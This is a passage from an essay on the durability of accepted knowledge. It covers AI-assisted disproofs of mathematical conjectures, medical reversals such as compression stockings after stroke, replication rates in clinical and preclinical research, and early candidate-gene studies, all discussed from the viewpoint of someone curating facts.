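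Proofs not checked by computer have a worse record on this problem. Two preprints from 2023 claimed that every such transformation has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace, which Claude's theorem contradicts. A peer-reviewed article from 2024 also claimed a solution, but it contained basic mistakes, according to the encyclopedia entry *Invariant subspace problem*.

Formal proofs also leave less for a curator to read. Anthropic's proof is 3,753 lines of Lean, but the curator only has to understand the statement and the definitions it uses.

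### Conjectures that experts believed

Mathematicians also have firm opinions about statements that nobody has proved. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that a square grid gives slightly more than $n$ pairs and conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for large enough $n$.

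In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified the model's construction in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* and obtained arrangements with about $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is roughly $6 \times 10^{-38}$. Any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero, however small, is enough to disprove the conjecture.

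Perhaps most experts had believed the unit distance conjecture. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it. He had thought it was probably true because it implied another of Erdős's conjectures, which mathematicians had since proved. This is a weak inference, because a false statement can have true consequences. Thomas Bloom pointed out that Erdős's confidence had probably led people to spend most of their effort on a proof. Eighty years without a counterexample is much weaker evidence if few people were looking for one.

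The Jacobian conjecture fell two months later. It concerns maps whose formulas are polynomials, and says that if such a map has a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant, another polynomial map reverses it. The determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point, and when it isn't zero the map is reversible nearby. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample. If $u$ stands for $1+xy$, the map is:

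$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} u^3 z + u(3u+1)\,y^2 \\ y + 3x\left(u^2 z + (3u+1)\,y^2\right) \\ x\left(5 - 3u - x^2 z\right) \end{pmatrix}$$

The polynomial map that disproves the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere, but it sends both $(0, 0, -1/4)$ and $(1, -3/2, 13/2)$ to $(-1/4, 0, 0)$, so it has no inverse. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the same construction works in every higher dimension, while the two-dimensional case remains open. Roytburg reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (2026) that the problem dated from 1939 and that mathematicians had verified the counterexample by the morning after it appeared.

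This result probably surprised experts less. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), John D. Cook reports that he asked Claude what mathematicians had believed, and Claude said they were divided. This is weak evidence, especially since Claude also told him that the conjecture was still open. That mistake shows that facts about mathematics can also become obsolete. "The Jacobian conjecture is open" was true for 87 years but is now false, so the statement needed a date.

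Refuted examples don't show that believed conjectures are usually false. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Brent also discusses, remained a conjecture for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published a proof in 1995. Gowers said he could more easily imagine an AI model that still lacked some essential abilities finding a counterexample than a proof. If refutations are easier for AI, the first conjectures it settles will include more false ones than a random sample would. Estimating how often believed conjectures are false would require a list of conjectures that experts believed, with the outcome of each.

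A predictor that had given the unit distance conjecture a 95% probability wouldn't necessarily have been badly calibrated, since one in twenty claims given that probability should turn out false. Labelling the conjecture as true would have been an error. The statement that Erdős proposed it in 1946 was safe to record and is still correct.

### What a program's output establishes

A computed result is extremely unlikely to be overturned if it is recorded only as the output of a particular program on a particular input. Anyone with the program can run it again to check. Broader claims based on the output are less secure the further they go beyond the calculation.

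Calculation alone can sometimes settle a mathematical question. A single map with the right properties refutes the Jacobian conjecture, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code that verifies Alpöge's map. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also checks the map in the proof assistant Isabelle.

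Brent used an even smaller calculation to refute a published theorem. A refereed paper from 2016 had claimed that two expressions involving the prime numbers were always equal. In 2021 another mathematician relied on the same argument in a claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Brent evaluated both expressions for one value and got 1.2158542 and 1.2230397. A short program could have revealed the error before publication.

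Calculations are much less reliable as support for a claim about infinitely many cases. In 1897 Franz Mertens studied a running total over the whole numbers up to $x$. A number counts as 0 if any prime divides it more than once. Otherwise it counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. His calculations suggested that the size of the total never exceeds $\sqrt{x}$, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985. Even if all of Mertens's sums were correct, they couldn't establish the claim for numbers he hadn't reached.

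Claims about the physical world need further assumptions. Suppose a program averages a year of thermometer readings from Zagreb and prints 55.9°F. It certainly printed that number, but the city's average temperature may have been different if the code has a bug, some readings are missing or the thermometer stood in the sun. A simulation's equations also may not describe the real system. The superconductor database that mixed calculated temperatures with measured ones had lost the distinction between a program's output and a fact about the world. A curator can preserve it by storing the program, its version and its input along with the output, and by recording what the output is supposed to show as a separate claim, whose truth the model has to estimate.

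## Medical treatments and clinical conclusions

Researchers can rerun a program on the same input and get the same output, but they can't repeat a drug trial on the same patients, and a second trial on other patients may well give a different answer. A curator who wants to include replicated findings or accepted treatments as facts therefore needs to know how often researchers have had to reverse such conclusions.

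### Practices that trials contradicted

Doctors adopt many treatments before anyone has tested them in a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Later trials sometimes show that a treatment is no better than what doctors did before, or than doing less. Researchers call this a medical reversal.

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal of Medicine from 2011 to 2017. They sorted the trials as follows.

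| Group of trials | Number |
|---|---|
| All randomised trials of a medical practice | 3,017 |
| Trials of new practices | 1,373 |
| Trials of established practices | 1,644 |
| – with positive or inconclusive results | 1,229 |
| – with an apparent reversal | 415 |
| Apparent reversals that a systematic review refuted | 19 |
| Remaining reversals | 396 |

The 396 reversals are 13% of all the trials but 24% of the trials of established practices. The 24% is more relevant to a curator, because a trial can't reverse a practice that nobody has adopted yet.

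An earlier count led by the physician Vinay Prasad, *A decade of reversal* (2013), gives a higher figure. It covers 363 articles that tested an established practice, all published in the New England Journal of Medicine from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice, 138 (38%) supported it and 79 (22%) were inconclusive.

Among tests of established practices, the 2013 count found a higher rate of reversals than the 2019 count. Among all articles about medical practices, new or old, it found a slightly lower rate, 11% (146 of 1,344) compared with 13%. The order changes because established practices made up only 27% of the articles in the earlier count and 54% of the trials in the later one. The later share may be higher partly because Herrera-Perez and colleagues defined "established" broadly. They counted a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or if there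 was proof that doctors used it outside trials, even if few did.

Both figures are easy to misread. The 40% refers only to practices that somebody tested and a leading journal wrote about, but Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) reported that "about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective". Researchers rarely spend years and millions of dollars testing a treatment that there is good reason to trust, and an ethics committee would not let them withhold insulin from people with type 1 diabetes. They mostly test doubtful practices, so the share that fails is probably higher than in medicine as a whole. Journal editors may also prefer surprising results, which would raise the share further.

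However, many weak practices are never tested in a trial. Public bodies and charities, without any industry money, paid for 253 of the 396 trials that reversed a practice (64%), and companies alone paid for 36 (9%). By comparison, companies funded between 35% and 49% of all trials registered in the main US registry from 2006 to 2014. A company has little reason to test a product that doctors already buy, so which old practices get a trial depends partly on who is willing to pay for one. The counts also have no follow-up time, because the practices had been in use for anything from a few years to many decades, so the 24% and 40% figures can't be converted into a hazard rate.

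Some of the reversals are uncertain. To check each one, Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for a systematic review, which collects all the studies on a question. Reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals (53%), were inconclusive about 109 (28%) and did not exist for 78 (20%). Counting only the confirmed ones would lower the share of established practices counted as reversed from 24% to 13%. One listed reversal, of the sleeping pill zopiclone, comes from a trial in which 16 people took the drug and 12 took a placebo.

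Another concerns breast cancer screening for women in their forties. In a British trial, about 161,000 women aged 39 to 41 received either yearly mammograms until the age of 48 or the usual care. After almost 11 years, the risk of dying from breast cancer was 17% lower in the screened group, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% lower to 4% higher. This is a reversal by the study's definition, because the difference wasn't statistically significant. But a curator who recorded "screening women in their forties doesn't prevent deaths from breast cancer" would be claiming more than the trial showed.

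The list also counts at least one practice twice. Two of the 20 reversals the paper describes in detail concern coronary bypass surgery on a beating heart. One trial found that patients were more likely to die within five years than after ordinary bypass surgery, and the other found no difference.

### Compression stockings after stroke

One reversal involved the use of tight stockings to prevent blood clots in stroke patients. Many people can't walk after a stroke, and clots may form in the deep veins of their legs. A clot that breaks loose can travel to the lungs and kill. Tight stockings squeeze the legs, which should keep the blood moving, and doctors had used them against various kinds of clots since the 1930s.

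Small trials had found that compression stockings prevented clots in surgical patients. National guidelines then recommended them for stroke patients too, "despite insufficient evidence", according to *Effectiveness of thigh-length graduated compression stockings*, by Dennis, Sandercock and colleagues. Their trial, CLOTS 1, was the first large test, and enrolled 2,518 patients who had had a stroke within the past week and could not move about. It took place at 64 centres in Britain, Italy and Australia, according to HealthDay's *Stockings do not appear to cut thrombosis risk after stroke*. The staff who looked for clots did not know which patients had worn stockings.

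| | Stockings (1,256 patients) | No stockings (1,262 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Clot in a deep vein at or above the knee | 126 (10.0%) | 133 (10.5%) |
| Skin breaks, ulcers, blisters or dead tissue | 64 (5%) | 16 (1%) |

The stockings made almost no difference to clots and damaged some patients' skin. A small benefit is still possible, since the confidence interval in *Patients with venous thromboembolism after spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage* allows for anything from 24% lower odds of a clot to 27% higher odds. (The summary by Herrera-Perez and colleagues puts 1,265 patients in the stockings group, apparently a misprint for 1,256. Copying errors are not confined to chemical databases.)

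Guidelines changed fairly quickly. When the trial appeared in 2009, an editorial quoted in Healio's *Thigh-length compression stocking did not reduce VTE after stroke* (2009) concluded that the guidelines "will need to be amended". British and European guidelines now advise against stockings for stroke patients, according to Stroke Training and Awareness Resources' *Graduated compression stockings (GCS)*.

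The trial's result is consistent with the surgical studies. Surgical patients can put on stockings before they stop moving, whereas stroke patients get them only once they are immobile, when a clot may already be forming. That would explain the different results, although nobody has tested it directly. In the terms used for the imaginary antibiotic A, "compression stockings prevent clots" was true only in some conditions, and the guideline left those conditions out.

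The claim now matters less even for surgical patients, because many of them get drugs that prevent clots. *Graduated compression stockings as adjuvant to pharmaco-thromboprophylaxis in elective surgical patients*, a British trial from 2020, adds to the evidence that stockings do little for patients on these drugs.

It would also be wrong to record that compression doesn't work after a stroke. A later trial, CLOTS 3, tested sleeves that inflate and deflate around the legs. Among patients whose stroke was caused by bleeding, 6.7% of those with the sleeves developed a clot, compared with 17.0% of those without. *Indications for medical compression stockings in venous and lymphatic disorders* reports that the earlier CLOTS 2 trial found more clots at or above the knee in patients who wore short stockings than in those who wore long ones. This is puzzling if long stockings do nothing. Perhaps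 short stockings cause clots, or long ones have a small benefit that CLOTS 1 missed.

### Influential studies, followed forward

Counts of reversals start from trials that overturned a practice. Other researchers have started from the original studies and followed them forward, so they can also count the findings that held up.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, examined 49 studies of treatments from 1990 to 2003 with more than 1,000 citations each. Of these, 45 claimed that a treatment worked. He compared each claim with later research that was either better controlled or of similar or larger size. Later research contradicted 7 of the 45 (16%), found a much weaker or more limited benefit for another 7 (16%), and confirmed 20 (44%). No comparable study had tested the remaining 11 (24%).

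Some of the contradicted claims were famous. A study that followed 48,470 nurses found 44% less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause. The women had chosen whether to take hormones, so the two groups could have differed in other ways. When a trial randomly assigned 16,608 women to hormones or a placebo, the hormones raised the risk of coronary events by 29%. Two observational studies and a trial of 2,002 patients suggested that vitamin E also protected the heart, but a larger trial found no benefit. In a trial with 200 patients, an antibody almost halved deaths from a type of blood infection, but in a trial with 2,199 it didn't reduce them.

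The weakened claims were closer to the truth. Two trials reported that stents, the small tubes that hold an artery open, reduced the need for a repeat procedure by 31% and 42%. The combined evidence from almost 10,000 patients suggested a reduction of about 10%. The drug zidovudine did slow HIV infection by 60% in the first year, but the benefit was gone after 18 months. Ioannidis notes that many of the differences in effect size could be due to chance. That fits Bailey's finding that medical researchers judge their uncertainties about as well as physicists do, but that the uncertainties in medicine are large.

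Later research had contradicted or weakened 8 of the 23 randomised trials from 1990 to 1995 (35%) and only 1 of the 16 from 1996 to 2003 (6%). The newer trials may have been better, but other researchers had also had much less time to check them.

Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, repeated the exercise for newer studies with more than 2,000 citations. They found 89 studies, but only 24 had a valid replication, meaning a later study of the same treatment, comparator, type of patient and type of outcome. By their main criterion, 20 of the 24 (83%) replicated. The original effects weren't exaggerated on average (the ratio of original to later effects was 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.21).

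Medicine seems to have improved, because only 59% of the older studies that others had tested (20 of 34) were successfully replicated under a similar criterion. However, much of the improvement may come from differences in method. The newer sample contains almost no observational studies, which did worst in the older sample. Without them, the older figure rises to 67%. If a replication only has to find a statistically significant benefit to count as successful, the rate is 87% for both periods.

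Success also depends heavily on the criterion. The later result fell inside the original study's confidence interval in 15 of 24 cases (62%), but the original result fell inside the later study's interval in only 9 (38%). The second test is too strict, since a large later study has a very narrow interval. One of the four failures was an early cancer trial in which tumours shrank in 13% of patients. They shrank in 27% in the later study, so the treatment looked better, but it counted as a failure because the intervals didn't overlap. Another was a European trial of prostate cancer screening, which found 20% fewer deaths from the disease. A combined analysis of several trials found 4% fewer, which wasn't statistically significant. In one of those trials, many men in the unscreened group got tested anyway, which would hide a real benefit.

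Newspaper coverage, like citations, is a sign of a study's influence. *Twenty-year follow-up of promising clinical studies reported in highly circulated newspapers* (Tajika, Tsujimoto and colleagues, 2023) followed up 100 studies behind 104 treatments that British and American newspapers had praised in 2000. By 2022, researchers had checked 86 of the treatments in stronger studies and confirmed a benefit for 59 of those 86 (69%).

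| Studies | Follow-up | Later research did not confirm a benefit | No comparable later research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 1990–2003 | up to 15 years | 7 of 34 (21%) | 11 of 45 (24%) |
| Highly cited, 2004–2018 | up to 20 years | 2 of 15 (13%) | 65 of 89 (73%) |
| In newspapers, 2000 | 22 years | 27 of 86 (31%) | 18 of 104 (17%) |

The 15 newer studies in the table's third column are those that reported a statistically significant benefit and had a valid replication. The table shows only whether a benefit exists, not how large it is, which is a fairly lenient test. Of the 59 confirmed treatments in the newspaper study, only 16 allowed a comparison of size, and the original estimate held up in 13 of those.

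A curator who insists on replication will therefore reject many good findings because nobody repeated them. Nearly three-quarters of the most famous recent trials would be rejected for this reason. Ioannidis points out that the original evidence is sometimes so strong that another trial would be unethical, so missing replications aren't always a bad sign.

Intensive care has a worse record. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery*, a research plan from October 2026, cites a survey of 158 intensive care practices tested in randomised trials up to 2016. Others had tried to reproduce the results for only 66 (42%), and more than half of those attempts disagreed with the original. *A new mathematical analysis of randomized trials applied to critical care syndromes*, a review from 2026, proposes a reason. Patients in intensive care trials often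 share a syndrome, which is a set of symptoms, rather than a disease with a single cause. Two trials of the same syndrome can therefore enrol patients with different mixtures of diseases, and a real effect in one trial may not appear in the other. This is still a hypothesis, but if it's right, larger trials won't solve the problem.

### How long conclusions about liver disease lasted

The highly cited studies had at most 15 or 20 years to fail. The liver specialists Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002) looked back further in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*. They collected 474 articles on cirrhosis and hepatitis from 1945 to 1999, mostly from the *Lancet* and *Gastroenterology*, and reduced each to its main conclusion. Six specialists, who didn't know when, where or by what method each conclusion had been reached, then classed it as still true, obsolete or false.

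In 2000 the team judged 285 of the 474 conclusions to be true (60%), 91 obsolete (19%) and 98 false (21%). They estimated the half-life of a conclusion at 45 years, meaning that half become obsolete or false in that time.

*Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010) reports that a partly new panel reviewed the judgments in 2009 and changed only five. Two conclusions went from true to false, one from true to obsolete, one from false to true and one from obsolete to true, which left 284 true, 90 obsolete and 100 false. However, this was not an independent check, because the specialists saw the earlier verdicts and only had to change them where necessary. A majority of specialists can also be wrong, like the mathematicians who believed the unit distance conjecture.

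In a 2002 study, only 57% of conclusions from meta-analyses still held after 20 years, compared with 85% for randomised trials and 87% for non-randomised studies. This is surprising because meta-analyses, which combine the numbers from several studies, usually rank as the best evidence in medicine.

The team's method could have produced this gap by itself. In 2002 the team counted every failed conclusion as having lasted from its publication until 2000, so one published in 1960 and refuted in 1965 counted as surviving for 40 years, while a false one from 1990 counted as failing after ten. Any conclusion from before 1980 was certain to "survive" for 20 years. This applied to 140 of the 220 non-randomised studies and 90 of the 170 randomised trials, but to none of the 84 meta-analyses.

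For the 2009 update, the team estimated the year each conclusion had actually failed, and the gap disappeared. After 25 years, 87% of the conclusions from meta-analyses still held, as did 92% of those from randomised trials and 87% of the others, and the differences were within the range of chance. But all three figures are higher than the 85% that the same paper gives for all conclusions after only 20 years, which is impossible because the share of surviving conclusions can't rise with time. Whether or not these figures are right, the study is no longer good evidence that conclusions from meta-analyses are less durable.

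The old method also affected the end of the survival curve. Clough, in *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*, quotes the 2002 figure of 26% survival at 50 years. Together with a half-life of 45 years, this would mean that about half of the conclusions that survived to 45 years failed in the next five.

Another result from 2002 did survive the update. Negative conclusions, such as "this drug doesn't help", lasted much longer than positive ones. After 50 years, 72% of the negative conclusions still held, compared with 40% of the positive ones. Poynard and colleagues explain this by assuming that most effects researchers look for don't exist, so "no effect" is usually the safer answer. The specialists also classed only 2% of the negative conclusions as obsolete, compared with 25% of the positive ones, which can become obsolete when a better drug replaces one that works.

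### Two yearly rates

POEMs, short for "patient-oriented evidence that matters", are brief summaries of new research for family doctors. Their editors scan about 100 journals each month and select studies that have a low risk of bias, measure something patients notice and could change what doctors do. A study showing that a drug lowers blood pressure wouldn't qualify on that basis alone, but one showing that it prevents strokes might.

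Researchers compared 408 randomised trials that had appeared as POEMs between 2002 and 2005 with the evidence in a medical reference work in 2019. After 12 to 17 years of follow-up, the evidence had reversed for 35 trials (9%), had not reversed for 359 (88%) and was unclear for 14 (3%).

To compare this with the liver study, we can convert both into constant hazard rates, with $(1-h)^t$ as the share still standing after $t$ years. For the liver conclusions, half were standing after 45 years:

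$$(1-h)^{45} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad h = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/45} \approx 1.5\%$$

For the POEMs, 373 of 408 were standing after about 14.5 years, the middle of the range:

$$(1-h)^{14.5} = \tfrac{373}{408}, \qquad h = 1 - \left(\tfrac{373}{408}\right)^{1/14.5} \approx 0.6\%$$

Using 12 years instead of 14.5 gives 0.7%, and using 17 gives 0.5%. The liver conclusions seem to have failed about two and a half times as fast, but most of the difference has causes other than the screening.

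First of all, the hazard rate of the liver conclusions wasn't constant. According to the 2009 update, 85% were standing after 20 years and 52% after 40. That works out at 0.8% a year for the first 20 years and 2.4% a year for the next 20. Since nobody had followed the POEMs for more than 17 years, the right comparison is with the 0.8%. (The higher rate later on doesn't have to mean that conclusions wear out with age. Only the older studies can have a long follow-up, and their methods were worse.)

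The liver study also counts obsolete conclusions as failures, and they make up 90 of its 190 failures. If the same split applied in the first 20 years, conclusions would have turned out false at a rate of about 0.4% a year. That is probably too low, because conclusions usually take time to become obsolete, so more of the early failures would be false ones. The true rate should be between 0.4% and 0.8%, which could be higher or lower than the 0.6% for POEMs.

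The comparison is still rough because the studies differ in other ways. One covers a single group of diseases and relies on specialists' opinions. The other covers primary care and used pairs of raters, who compared each trial with a reference work. The raters also counted a trial as "not reversed" if nobody had studied the question again, so some of the 359 may be in that category only because they were never retested.

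Leaving out the unclear cases, only 2 of the 114 POEM trials from 2002 had reversed (2%), compared with 33 of the 280 from the next three years (12%). The 2002 trials should have had the most reversals because they had the longest follow-up. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, so a single yearly reversal rate is at best a crude summary.

In 18 of the reversals, a treatment that had seemed better turned out not to be, and in 17, later research found a difference the first trial had missed. For example, a 2003 trial with 184 children found that a steroid didn't noticeably speed up relief from a sore throat. Six years later, a combined analysis of several trials with 369 children found that steroids brought relief about six hours sooner. Negative conclusions from small trials can therefore be wrong too, although negative conclusions about liver disease lasted well.

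### What screening buys

It would be fairer to test screening within a single set of studies. The 45 highly cited studies that Ioannidis followed are suitable because he lists the design and fate of each one. Suppose a curator had admitted only randomised trials that measured outcomes that matter to patients. Both requirements match or resemble rules used to select POEMs.

| Rule | Studies admitted | Contradicted | Weakened |
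|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 7 (16%) | 7 (16%) |
| Randomised trials only | 39 | 3 (8%) | 6 (15%) |
| Randomised trials with patient outcomes | 38 | 2 (5%) | 6 (16%) |

The two rules together would have removed five of the seven contradicted studies. One was a report on nine patients with lung failure who absorbed more oxygen after inhaling nitric oxide. Later trials with 535 patients found that the gas didn't improve survival. Another was a trial report that wrongly concluded that hormones would prevent heart disease because they improved women's cholesterol and other blood markers. The rules would also have removed one correct finding, that a form of vitamin A works against a rare leukaemia, because it came from a series of 22 patients without a control group.

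Screening would have done much less to catch exaggerated effects, because six of the seven weakened studies were randomised trials with patient outcomes and would have passed. Trial size might have been a better guide. The randomised trials that later research contradicted or weakened had a median of 624 patients, compared with 2,165 for the others. A curator could include the direction of an effect after one good trial and wait for a second before including how large the effect is.

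The numbers in the table are small, and it's easy to choose good rules when you already know the outcomes. Other sets show a weaker benefit from randomisation. In the newspaper study, later research confirmed 31 of 44 randomised trials (70%) and 19 of 31 observational studies (61%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the liver study, conclusions from high-quality research lasted no longer than other conclusions. Ioannidis suggests that observational studies did so badly in his sample because they were famous, and people want to test famous claims.

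All of these rules also depend on the patients and data in a trial being real. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, published in 2025, describes a trustworthiness check of 374 randomised trials in 18 systematic reviews on pregnancy and childbirth, which 95 trials (25%) failed. Leaving those trials out changed 14 of the reviews and changed the conclusions of six in important ways. An international guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome excluded 45% of otherwise eligible trials for similar reasons.

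A trial that fails such a check isn't necessarily fraudulent, but the check found problems in a type of evidence that the rule about randomisation would have accepted. Journals have since withdrawn a growing number of trials because of doubtful data, according to *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, but many others remain in the literature. Even a curator who takes the seemingly cautious approach of using conclusions from systematic reviews depends on the trials the reviewers included.

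## Laboratory biology and gene associations

Before doctors test a new drug on patients, biologists usually test it on cells in a dish and on mice. Two large projects tried to repeat preclinical experiments of this kind, and most of the effects they looked for were much weaker or absent, even though laboratories can control these experiments far more tightly than a hospital can control a trial. Human genetics once had a similar problem, but geneticists changed their standard of proof, and most of the associations they now accept hold up.

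### Repeating famous cancer experiments

Drug companies were among the first to report trouble repeating laboratory studies. Bayer reported that it could confirm 25% of the promising studies it tried to repeat, and Amgen reported 11%, according to *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021). The companies released very little about the studies or their own methods, so nobody can check these figures, and they are now mainly of historical interest.

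The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology did the same kind of work in public. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains that the team selected 53 of the most cited and most read papers on cancer biology from 2010 to 2012. All but three had appeared in the Nature, Cell or Science families of journals. The team picked 193 experiments that supported the papers' main conclusions and planned to have reviewers approve each protocol before laboratory work began.

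From 2013 to 2020 the team completed only 50 of the 193 experiments (26%), from 23 papers. None of the 193 was described in enough detail to repeat without asking the original authors for help. One description, for example, didn't say how many cells the researchers had injected into their mice. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help at all or didn't reply. The team couldn't get any of the original data for 131 experiments (68%). Once work began, 67% of the approved protocols needed changes, and the team could make only 41% of those changes. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* covers four papers for which laboratory work began but stopped without any result.

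The 50 completed experiments are therefore not a random sample of the 193. If careless authors also write vague descriptions, the uncompleted experiments may have been less reliable. But among the completed experiments, neither the authors' help nor their willingness to share materials consistently predicted success, which is mildly reassuring.

Many experiments measured more than one thing, such as tumour size and survival, so the 50 experiments tested 158 effects. The original papers had reported a positive effect in 136 of these cases. The table covers the positive effects for which the original paper gave numbers and not just a picture.

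| Criterion for success | Effects that met it |
|---|---|
| New effect in the same direction | 80 of 101 (79%) |
| Old and new data together statistically significant | 60 of 97 (62%) |
| New effect inside the original's 95% prediction interval | 56 of 97 (58%) |
| New effect in the same direction and significant | 42 of 97 (43%) |
| New effect inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 42 of 97 (43%) |
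| Original effect inside the new 95% confidence interval | 17 of 97 (18%) |
| New effect at least as large as the original | 3 of 97 (3%) |

The 79% is less impressive than it looks, because an effect that doesn't exist will still come out in the original direction half of the time. If real effects always reappeared in the original direction, 59 real effects and 42 nonexistent ones would give the observed 80 successes, so about 58% of the effects would be real. This estimate is rough because several effects often come from the same paper.

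The prediction interval is also a lenient test. It's the range in which a new result should fall 95% of the time, given the original data. If the original experiment was small, this range is very wide, which makes the original result hard to contradict. Testing the combined data is lenient too, because they include the original result, which may be exaggerated.

Of the new results, 43% were significant and in the same direction as the originals. This figure is easier to interpret because the team calculated that it should have been about 87% if the original results had been accurate. Seven of the 97 were significant in the opposite direction.

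Errington and colleagues found that 39 of 97 positive effects (40%) passed at least three of five criteria, compared with 12 of 15 findings of no effect (80%). Negative conclusions about liver disease also lasted longer than positive ones.

Most of the effects that did reappear were far smaller. The project measured each effect as the difference between the treated and untreated groups, divided by the spread within the groups. The median effect fell from 2.96 to 0.43, a drop of 85%. If the data follow a normal distribution, the average treated sample lies beyond 99.8% of the untreated ones at an effect of 2.96, but beyond only two-thirds of them at 0.43.

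Effects shrank by about the same proportion in animal experiments (84%) as in other experiments (78%). But the original effects in animals were smaller, so the same shrinkage left more of them too small to detect. In animal experiments, 3 of 25 effects (12%) were significant in the same direction, compared with 39 of 72 (54%) in other experiments. A curator would therefore learn more from the size of the original effect than from whether the experiment used mice.

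These percentages don't depend on follow-up time the way reversals in medicine do, because the team tested a fixed list of experiments once, within ten years of publication, instead of waiting for others to find the errors. The percentages do depend on the quality of the new experiments.

Some false findings might be acceptable in preclinical research if it rarely missed a good drug, because clinical trials would expose them. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical research to a diagnostic machine used to pick ideas for clinical trials. They think many of the findings it picks aren't reproducible, but say that judging it also requires knowing how often it misses real effects.

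Those false positives can still lead to expensive clinical trials. Earlier studies had reported that more than 100 drugs slowed the nerve disease ALS in mice, but none did when a research institute retested them. Eight of them had failed in clinical trials with thousands of participants. A curator who labels preclinical findings as true has no later trial to show which ones are wrong.

### Ordinary experiments in Brazil

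The cancer papers were famous, so their claims may be more surprising or better supported than most. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026) instead sampled experiments at random from papers that researchers in Brazil published between 1998 and 2017.

The project covered three common methods. One uses a dye to estimate how many cells in a dish are alive, another measures how active a gene is, and the third measures anxiety in rats and mice by how they explore a raised maze. The organisers chose 20 experiments for each method and assigned each experiment to three laboratories. The experiments had to be cheap and use materials anyone could buy, which avoided many of the obstacles in the cancer project. From each paper, the organisers took the first statistically significant comparison that met their rules. The laboratories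 received the method but not the paper or its result.

Fifty-six laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications. A committee that hadn't seen the results then rejected 53 of them, for reasons such as departures from the protocol or too few samples. This left 90 replications of 45 experiments.

| Criterion for success | Experiments that met it |
|---|---|
| Original effect inside the range predicted from the replications | 17 of 39 (44%) |
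| At least half of the laboratories judged the replication a success | 19 of 45 (42%) |
| Combined new effect inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 13 of 45 (29%) |
| At least half of the replications significant, in the same direction | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| Combined new effect significant, in the same direction | 9 of 45 (20%) |

In the original experiments, the median difference between the two groups was 80%. In the replications it was 8%.

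The replicating laboratories were probably responsible for some of the failures. They departed from the protocol in 95% of all replications, often because the cells or animals didn't behave as expected, and the pandemic closed many laboratories for long periods. Their measurements also varied more than the published ones (about four times as much for gene activity), which made real effects harder to detect. Among the 35 experiments with enough data to allow for this extra variation, between 26% and 38% replicated, depending on the criterion. Including the rejected replications made little difference.

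The original published results also seem to be part of the problem. Replications of the same experiment typically agreed better with each other than with the original, as one would expect if journals prefer large effects. But the replications also differed a lot among themselves, so the project can't always determine which result is right. The Initiative argues that Brazilian researchers have difficulty repeating one another's findings in either case. Which laboratory made the mistake also hardly matters to a curator if neither result is safe to label as true.

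The rates apply to single comparisons, not to whole papers. The first significant comparison in a paper is often a preliminary test or a low dose, so the main conclusion may hold even if that comparison fails to replicate. However, a curator who extracts individual results from papers would be collecting single comparisons of this kind.

Neither the journal's prestige nor the university's ranking predicted which results would replicate, although Lemaitre and colleagues had found that both did in research on fruit-fly immunity. Other researchers' guesses were better predictors. Before the experiments began, 70 researchers read summaries and estimated the chance of success. They were too optimistic overall, but their estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the strength of the new evidence.

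### Genes chosen in advance

Human DNA differs from person to person at millions of places, called *variants*. Geneticists say that a variant is associated with a disease if it is more common in people who have the disease than in people who don't.

In the 1990s it was too expensive to test the whole genome, so researchers picked *candidate genes* that seemed likely to matter. For depression, the favourite was a gene that helps transport serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. One variant of this gene comes in a short and a long version. Early studies linked this variant to depression, but others couldn't confirm the link. In the early 2000s a paper proposed an explanation for the conflicting results, that the short version makes people more vulnerable to stressful events. By July 2018 this paper had more than 8,000 citations.

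The idea was reasonable, but the studies were much too small. A review of 103 studies of such gene-environment interactions from 2000 to 2009 found a median sample of 345 people. The variant most strongly associated with depression in a large 2018 study changes the odds of the disease by only 4.4%. A study needs about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, even at the ordinary threshold for significance.

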